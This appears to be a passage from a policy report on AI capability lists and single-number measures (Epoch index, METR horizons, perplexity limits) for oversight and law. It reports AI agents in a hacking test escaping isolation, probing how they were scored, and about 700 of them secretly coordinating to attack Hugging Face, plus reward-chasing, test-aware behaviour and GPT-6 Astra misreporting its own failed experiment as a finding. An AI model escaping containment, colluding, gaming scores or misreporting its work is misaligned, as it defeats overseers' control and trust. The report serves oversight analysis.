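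| Capability named in 2023 | Evidence by late 2026 | Has it appeared? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | AI agents carried out most of an espionage campaign and later broke into Hugging Face. | Yes |
| Deception | Criminals reportedly used deepfakes to defraud Arup of $25 million. | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | In experiments, conversations with chatbots changed people's political opinions. | Yes |
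| Political strategy | Models can forecast world events well, but there is little evidence that they can help someone gain power. | Unclear |
| Weapons acquisition | A model helped non-experts write feasible virus protocols, but a laboratory trial found no significant effect on completing the work. | Partly |
| Long-horizon planning | Agents worked on joint projects for days before and during the Hugging Face attack. | Yes |
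| AI development | Developers use models for much of their programming. The evidence that a model can build a new AI system from scratch is weaker. | Partly |
| Situational awareness | The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and tried to find out how it was scored. | Yes |
| Self-proliferation | The same agents escaped their isolated environment. The evidence that a model can earn money and pay for its own computing power is weaker. | Partly |

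Five of the nine capabilities have clearly appeared and three have appeared in part. This is a good result, but it overstates the list's accuracy. "Deception" and "long-horizon planning" are so broad that some event was almost certain to fit them. At least one capability was already visible in 2023, since the paper mentions that testers had used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on the website TaskRabbit. Anyone who scores a forecast after the event is also likely to read it generously.

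A table like this also can't show what the list left out. In July 2026, during the OpenAI hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents assigned work to others. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the group, which helped the agents reach goals none could have reached alone.

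The 2023 table has no entry for this. The closest entry is self-proliferation, which includes a model's ability to operate many other AI systems. Shevlane and colleagues mentioned collusion between AI systems, but in a separate list of behaviours that would show a model is misaligned. A team that used the table as its checklist and tested one agent at a time would have had no reason to test what a thousand agents could do together.

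The paper called its list "non-exhaustive" and named unknown paths to harm as a limit of testing. It advised developers to watch for unexpected behaviour after release and design new tests around it. This was good advice, but a tester in 2023 could not have learned from it to look for coordination in particular.

A steward should repeat this exercise every year with a list that is about three years old. It should write down what would count as success for each entry before anyone gathers evidence, and have two people score the entries separately. It should then review the ten most serious incidents of the past year and ask which entry, if any, would have led testers to look for the ability involved. In July's case, the incident review would lead to a new entry on unauthorised coordination, with a test that runs many agents at once.

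If the steward's searches are improving, the share of serious incidents that its older releases didn't cover should fall over time. But this comparison can only reveal gaps that have led to a visible event, so it won't find a missing biological danger that nobody has exploited yet.

### What a catch-all clause can cover

Even together, these methods will miss some dangers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how a treaty can cover weapons it doesn't name. It defines any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the chemical is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or protection against chemical attack, and its type and amount suit that purpose. The convention also has three schedules that list some chemicals by name or family. The schedules determine what governments must routinely declare and what inspectors check, but a chemical that isn't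 on them can still be illegal as a weapon.

Novichok agents, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret, were missing from the schedules for more than 20 years. A Soviet chemist revealed the programme in the 1990s, but in 2013 scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, said they had too little information to comment on the agents. In March 2018 attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, also poisoning his daughter. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after coming into contact with the same kind of agent.

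Under the catch-all clause, the attack clearly breached the convention even though no schedule named the agent. Britain could ask the OPCW for help without waiting for the treaty to be amended, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed which chemical the attackers had used.

But the missing entry still weakened oversight. Governments had no routine duty to declare facilities that made small amounts of these agents for defence research, and the strict limits on producing and transferring the most dangerous scheduled chemicals didn't apply. The convention's members agreed to add Novichok agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. An earlier listing would have given inspectors and other governments more chances to notice a hidden weapons programme, though it might not have prevented the attack, because a government hiding such a programme would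 probably not have declared it.

Even the new entries didn't cover everything. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent. The OPCW found that it was similar to the newly listed agents but was not on the schedules. The catch-all clause covered that attack too.

A capability list could likewise combine named entries with a general rule. For example, the steward could ask developers to report any capability with a credible path to severe harm, even if no entry describes it. The steward would then have 30 days to publish a provisional entry or explain its refusal. Lawmakers could make such reporting compulsory.

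The comparison fails because an AI developer usually has a lawful purpose, while a government that stockpiles a nerve agent for an attack does not. A model that could cause harm may also help millions of people with ordinary work. The harm may come from a customer who misuses the model, or from AI agents acting in ways that nobody intended. A clause for AI therefore has to refer to what a model can do and the harm that could follow, which are harder to judge than whether somebody meant to make a weapon.

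An unlisted capability can also be harder to detect than an unlisted chemical. After a poisoning, chemists can analyse a sample and identify a substance that isn't on any list, but a model's capability may stay hidden until somebody gives the model the right task and tools. A developer could therefore comply with the clause by never looking. To prevent this, the steward should ask for a minimum amount of open-ended testing, in which testers explore what a model can do without a list of expected results, and for a summary of anything surprising they find.

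The clause is useful if developers file reports under it and some of those reports become entries. If a year passes without any reports, the steward should not conclude that there was nothing to report until it has asked how much open-ended testing the developers have done.

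## Measuring capability with one number

A single-number measure may show an overseer a change that no entry on a list covers. Three are especially prominent in late 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks, METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete half the time, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity to set limits that every leading developer would respect. Within two weeks, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with data showing how misleading perplexity can be.

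### Many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the best model scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results.

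Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe how the research group Epoch AI joins old and new benchmarks into one scale. They assume that each model has a single capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which is how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

P(success) = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

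The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and gives an S-shaped curve. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2:

| Model's capability | *a*(*C* − *D*) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | −3 | 5% |
| 145 | 0 | 50% |
| 150 | 1 | 73% |
| 165 | 4 | 98% |

Epoch works backwards from the scores to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. A model that scores 73% on this benchmark should have a capability of about 150. If it also scores 30% on a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, that score implies a capability of about 151.5, and the fitted value will lie between the two. Epoch can then place a newer model on the same scale even if it was tested only on the harder benchmark. Ho and colleagues placed around 200 models this way, using around 40 benchmarks.

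The formula also shows why a benchmark stops being useful near its ceiling. With a slope of 0.2, raising a score from 50% to 51% adds 0.2 points to the estimated capability, but raising it from 98% to 99% adds 3.5. A few faulty questions could change the score by that one percentage point.

The scale is arbitrary, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-5's score is about 15% higher, but that doesn't make it 15% more capable, just as 23 °C is not 15% hotter than 20 °C.

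Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives index scores up to December 2025. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 154 (confidence interval 151.5 to 158.4), and GPT-5.2 had 152 (149 to 157). The intervals overlap, so the index could not show which model was better. The best score had risen almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. Epoch dates the acceleration to April 2024, around the time developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

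Newer scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, which is fitted to internal as well as public benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An unreleased Anthropic model from November scored 186.3. Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones, so the three-point gap between the released models may not be real.

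An index of this kind could be used to warn that AI progress is speeding up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. When Anthropic published scores for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, *Over eight months of progress in two* treated the jump as a possible sign that AI development had become permanently faster. But Ho and colleagues call a single number "over-simplified", and they warn that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without making it better at anything else.

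### The length of task a model can finish

METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. It fits a curve of this form:

P(success) = σ(*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* is how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. If a model has a five-hour horizon and *b* is 0.6, it should complete 50% of five-hour tasks, 77% of 75-minute tasks, and 23% of 20-hour tasks. It should reach 80% on tasks of about one hour. The time horizon therefore exaggerates what a business can safely delegate, but it may understate the danger from an attacker who can try again after each failure.

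METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of nearly five hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model worked on them. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic compares the estimate with its records of Claude Code, its programming tool, where Claude worked for only about 42 minutes at a time even at the 99.9th percentile. Anthropic adds that METR's tests have no human interruptions or real-world consequences.

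METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Epoch AI notes that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

This measure gets less precise as models complete more of the tasks. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from six hours to 98, and warned that its set of tasks was nearly saturated. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, there is little data on how long a task must be before the model's success rate falls to 50%. METR can fix this only by adding tasks that take people days or weeks, which it has to pay skilled people to attempt.

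*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a critical essay from 2025, objects that METR's long tasks are harder in ways besides length. The short ones may need only a web search, while the long ones tend to need specialised knowledge of machine learning. A model could therefore gain a longer horizon by learning more about machine learning, without getting better at long tasks in general. An overseer worried about long-running cyberattacks should look at results on long hacking tasks in particular.

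### Predicting the next word

Perplexity requires no exam questions at all. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": testers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They repeat this for each of the *N* tokens in a text and calculate

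perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4, the average of −ln *p* is about 0.80 and the perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2. The model is as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the average itself, before taking the exponential, and call it log-perplexity or loss. A lower value is better.

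In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most of the seemingly varied progress in AI comes from one skill, predicting text. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because a token that a model assigns probability *p* can be stored in about −log₂ *p* bits. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, or 1.31 bits per token. GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, or 1.10 bits, so it could store the same text in 16% less space.

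OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI links a value of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects more transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. From there, at the 2026 rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in under three months and 0.68 in about four.

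Pachocki doesn't know what those capabilities will be and says that developers may not be testing for them. An overseer who sees the loss falling can therefore expect new capabilities without knowing whether the model will get better at mathematics or at hacking.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One milestone he suggests is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

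Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". She points out that OpenAI doesn't specify in the statement where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

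Perplexity doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as an exam score does, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. There is also some evidence that abilities depend on it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes did equally well on a range of tasks if they had the same loss, and that some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain level. But they trained their models on the same data with the same tokenizer, whereas competing companies use different data and tokenizers.

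### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own losses back to the first Claude. He calls loss an excellent research tool and considers it a better guide to capability than training compute, which some laws use as a threshold. But he sees three problems with using loss as the basis for a limit.

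One is that loss describes a model only as it was before reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports these figures from his article:

| Model | Loss, on its developer's own scale | Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
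| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's graph also shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. They are 26 points apart on Epoch's index. An overseer who watched only perplexity from 2023 to 2025 would have missed most of the progress in AI.

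In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a limit on perplexity could slow capability gains. Among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, index scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the best models would gain ten points in a year, those held at a fixed perplexity would still gain about five. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Developers who faced a limit would also probably put more effort into other kinds of training.

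Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should, for example by changing how they end a training run or by training the model partly for a different objective. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. But to lower its score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

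Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a milder version. Suppose a developer trains a model to give a probability of one in a million to a token that makes up 1% of the test text. That token alone adds 0.01 × 13.8, or about 0.14, to the average loss, which cancels out almost a year of progress at the 2026 rate.

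Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to chase scores. He compares four recent Claude models that had the same training after pretraining, and those with stronger pretraining behaved better. In an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

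This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes. There are only four models, all from one company, and Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Stronger pretraining also brings a risk, because OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan expects AI monitors to improve as well. His first two objections are much better supported than this one.

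Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project accept several of the criticisms but still support a limit. They think a limit that ignores advances outside pretraining is incomplete but would still slow the development of new capabilities, and that developers could amend it after the first attempts to cheat. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If somebody stole those methods, or the limit ended, capabilities could jump quickly. They would therefore like to restrict research on training methods too.

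Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measurements: an index score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models, and developers would wait some days before using a new model for their own research. OpenAI's proposal also mentions "other measurements", so the two companies disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss.

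### The problem of comparing companies

A common limit also requires a common scale, which doesn't yet exist. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 looks far better than GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, but Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −ln *p* add up to 60 for each. The log-perplexity is 0.60 if one company splits the passage into 100 tokens, but 0.40 if the other splits it into 150.

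Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, as long as everyone used the same text. OpenAI's test text is private code, which it is unlikely to give to a competitor. Larsen and colleagues think an independent organisation could fairly easily make a shared dataset. The dataset would have to stay secret, because a model trained on the text would predict it much too well.

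Even on the same text, a model with lower perplexity can be wrong more often. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a more confident model can have worse perplexity unless its accuracy rises enough to match. For example, on questions with two options, model A might be right 90% of the time and always give its choice a probability of 99.9%, while model B is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice 70%. A's log-perplexity would be about 0.69 and B's about 0.53, so B would appear better although it makes twice as many mistakes. This matters more in a close comparison between competitors than in a comparison of one developer's successive models, which usually improve in both perplexity and accuracy.

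### Why one number works at all

One number can describe a model's ability at programming, chemistry and translation. The usual explanation is that a larger model with more and better training data improves at most things at once, so scores on different benchmarks rise together. Statisticians measure how closely the scores move together by finding the single factor that explains the most variation in them.

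In a 2024 study of openly available models, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that one factor explained nearly 80% of the variation across common benchmarks, and that three factors explained about 97%. They interpreted the three as general ability, reasoning and programming. In late 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second factor in the index's data. It separated models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at mathematics and vision from others, and he jokingly named it "Claudiness" after the models that had the most of it.

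Even when the first factor is large, models with the same general ability can differ widely in a particular skill. Suppose general ability explains 80% of the variation in hacking scores, and those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Among models with the same general ability, the standard deviation is 20 × √0.2, or about nine points. If the remaining differences follow a normal distribution, about one in three pairs of these models would differ by 13 points or more in hacking.

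The share also depends on which models are in the sample. If every pair of *k* benchmarks has the same positive correlation, *r*, the first factor explains

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the variation. With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, that is 82%. A sample that runs from GPT-3.5 to the latest models will have high correlations, because the newest models beat the oldest at almost everything. Among the leading models of a single month, overall ability is nearly the same and their particular strengths account for more of the differences. If the correlation there is only 0.3, the first factor explains 37%. A single number is therefore best at showing progress over several years, and much less useful for choosing safeguards for two new models of similar overall strength.

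The factor also reflects only what the benchmarks test. McFadyen and colleagues found that giving models far larger token budgets helped much more in hacking and mathematics than in medicine. An index built mostly from medical exams would have shown little change. Almost no public benchmark measures whether a model can help a novice in a virology laboratory.

### Numbers have versions too

A single number can be hard to compare over time because its maintainers revise it, just as they revise a list. Ho and colleagues originally put progress at about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On Epoch's current scale, the gap between those two models is nearly 13 points. Anthropic's version uses the same style of units but scores o3 at 149, while Epoch scores it at 146.8, with an interval that ends at 148.9. A law that applied to models "above 148" would cover o3 under Anthropic's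 version but not under Epoch's.

When Epoch adds a benchmark, it refits its whole statistical model, so an older AI model's score can change even though nobody has retested it. Scores far from the two fixed points, 130 and 150, are especially sensitive to refitting. If new data widened the underlying gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 5% and left everything else alone, a model at 180 would drop to 177.6, a change larger than the current difference between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Anyone who cites a score should therefore give the date of the fit, just as they would give the release number of a capability list.

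In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks and recalculated the time horizons of earlier models. A chart that mixes old and new horizons would show jumps caused by the change in tasks.

Perplexity depends on the test text and on how that text is split into tokens, and both can change. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for this. He also reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the steep fall in 2026 is partly an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. One check would be to score the same 13 models on new text that nobody used in training, which is possible only if OpenAI has kept the version of each model from before reinforcement learning.

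## Using lists and numbers in oversight and law

A government that oversees frontier AI has to decide which developers to regulate, what they must test, which safeguards they need, when they must stop and what the public should know. Neither a capability list nor a single-number measure suits all of these decisions. Laws in Europe and California already combine the two. They identify the most powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them, then name dangers that the developers must assess.

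### Two models with the same average

Suppose a government rates models from 1 to 5 on five dangers. If a model reaches level 4 on any of them, its developer must restrict access until outside testers have approved the safeguards. Three invented models get these ratings:

| Model | Cyber offence | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Manipulation | Loss of control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
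| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Models A and B have the same average and C has a higher one, but only A reaches level 4. A government that relied on the average would have to restrict all three models or leave A unrestricted.

The average also treats every step between levels as equally large. If each level stood for ten times the expected damage of the level below, the four levels in the table would be numbered 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The averages would then be 200.8 for A, 6.4 for B and 100 for C, which would put A first. Nobody knows the true spacing, so the ranking depends on how someone chose to number the levels.

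The highest level in each profile would be a better single number here, but the government couldn't tell from it whether to call in network engineers or virologists.

The level 4 rule may be too lenient with C. A model that is fairly good at hacking, biology and deception could combine these skills in an attack that none of the five ratings measures. The government could require tests of whole attacks for any model that reaches level 3 in three or more categories.

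### A danger outside the five

Suppose that B is one of the leading models of its time, and that its successor arrives six months later. It gets the same five ratings as B, but its score on a general index is 14 points higher. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a rise of about seven points over six months would have been normal.

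The successor may have gained an ability that none of the five ratings covers, so the profile would show no change. One such ability is coordinating with hundreds of other agents, as the models that attacked Hugging Face did. The jump in the index gives the overseer a reason to order open-ended testing, although the testers may find only that the model has improved at mathematics.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. That was ten points more than Fable 5.1. At 14 points a year, such a gain should take more than eight months, but Anthropic had released the first Fable 5 model only five months earlier. Part of the gain may come from refitting the index, but an overseer would still have had good reason to ask what had changed.

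The general index score can also fail to reflect a new danger. If a developer trained a model on a large collection of virology data, the model might become much more helpful with pathogens while its score hardly changed.

### Whom to regulate and what to test

Developers need to know whether a law covers them before they start training, and the results of dangerous-capability tests come too late for that. They can estimate training compute in advance. A common method multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives

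6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

A list of dangerous capabilities isn't enough on its own to determine when a developer's duties begin. If duties began only when a test found a dangerous capability, a developer could avoid them by not testing.

A common mistake is to treat compute, or any other general number, as a measure of danger. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, Epoch AI used GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, to attack six versions of the Firefox browser. The model identified flaws by studying security patches that hadn't yet reached users, then built working attacks for about $1,000 each. GLM 5.3 doesn't lead Epoch's index, but it may be a greater threat to people with unpatched browsers than a stronger model whose developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. A law that uses a number to decide who must test therefore needs another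 way to cover models below the threshold.

The list is much more useful than a general number for deciding what to test, because each entry describes a task and a pass mark. A general number can help decide when to test, for example if a developer has to repeat its tests whenever the index score rises by five points. It can't replace the tests, because the best model overall may not be the best at a particular task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. An overseer worried about AI-written malware might therefore have tested the wrong model by testing only the overall leader.

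Overseers who use lists can be tempted to test only the listed capabilities and to overlook who the attacker is. CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an attacker's resources to a ladder, to which AI can add rungs. A state with centrifuges and trained engineers may need help with only one part of a weapons design, while a novice who gets the same help still has no enriched uranium. A rating of 2 for nuclear weapons is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers specify which kind of attacker they had in mind.

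### Safeguards and access

A model's capability score does not show who may use the model or for what purposes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. An index score for the underlying model would be the same for both products, even though Mythos 5.2 would be much more useful to a criminal.

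Testing the finished product doesn't give one clear number either. When Fable 5 receives a question on certain sensitive topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports what happened when the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 with this substitution and without it:

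| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18%, second place | 55.56%, 94th place |

With the safeguards on, the science score fell by more than 37 points but the overall score barely changed, so somebody who watched only the overall score would hardly have noticed the safeguards. To decide how strong the safeguards should be, an overseer would also need a test with them off.

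A capability list is the better tool here because it connects each danger to a specific remedy, which doesn't have to be in the model. CSIS recommends protecting whichever barrier AI is weakening. If models get better at designing viruses, for example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request. The US government published a framework for this screening in 2023, but its revision, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later. Stricter refusals by one developer's model would do little about that gap, since an attacker could use a different model and order from the same supplier.

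### When to halt development

The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of threshold that companies apply in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company released the model without more safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" is the point where the safeguards are good enough for work to continue. An entry on a capability list can define the enabling capability precisely, but judging the safeguards requires separate tests, such as paying experts to try to get past them.

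A general numerical measure works more like a speed limit, which is how OpenAI proposed to use perplexity. It can slow a developer before anyone knows which danger will come next. But it may also stop harmless progress, or developers may switch to training methods the measure doesn't capture, as Kaplan warned.

Long lists also produce more false alarms. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting that a harmless model has crossed a threshold, and the errors are independent. With five entries, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 50 entries it is 92%, so almost every developer would have to stop for no reason. If a halt requires two positive results in a row for the same entry, the chance of a false alarm over 50 entries falls to about 12%. But a faulty test may fail the same way twice, so a different team should design the second test.

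A rule for halting must also cover inconclusive tests. OpenAI treated Astra as a possible Critical model as soon as it could no longer rule that level out. If the rule had required proof that the model was Critical, the company could have continued without slowing down while it looked for that proof. For most entries, a short pause while testers investigate is a reasonable compromise, but for the few that could lead to mass deaths, the developer should have to show that the model lacks the capability.

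### What to tell the public

Newspapers and politicians like single numbers because they make rankings easy, but the order can change depending on what is measured. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

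| Measure | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, earlier models | GPT-6 Astra: 166 | Fable 5.1: 164 |
| Epoch's work tasks, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | Fable 5.1: 65% |
| Epoch's index, newer models | GPT-6.2 Astra: roughly level with Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2: 174 |
| Epoch's work tasks, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% | Fable 5.2: 82% |

The 17-point gap in November is large for two models with nearly equal index scores. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can grade, while Epoch's staff graded their own tasks by hand. In October, for instance, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that gave the models being tested too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic grader that checked only whether the report had all its parts might have accepted the report.

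None of the six models in the November test met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% means a failed task, which somebody still has to check and repair. Overseers should be careful about taking comfort from this, because an attacker may need only one attempt to succeed, and many kinds of attack don't require the polish of a report that a company could publish.

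Epoch's tasks also represent one small organisation. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance, cybersecurity and biology, but found it weak at software engineering. They deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect the best models to matter less. Both companies can therefore truthfully advertise first place. A public report should give the general number so readers can follow progress over the years, along with the profile and the date of each test.

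### The OECD's profile

Governments already have one published profile of AI's abilities. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They cover nine areas: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each area has five levels, described in words, with level 5 roughly matching what people can do. The OECD put AI at level 2 or 3 in every area and didn't add up the levels.

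An official with no technical training can see from these descriptions that AI is better at some things than others, which an index doesn't show. The format would suit a capability list.

The contents of the OECD's ratings would not suit oversight. The OECD rates the state of AI as a whole, so an overseer can't use its ratings to distinguish one model from another. It also rates abilities that are mostly harmless, and a level for "vision" can't trigger a safeguard. It uses "manipulation" to mean handling physical objects. A reader who took the word in the sense of OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's frameworks might misread a level 2 rating as meaning that AI was bad at deceiving voters.

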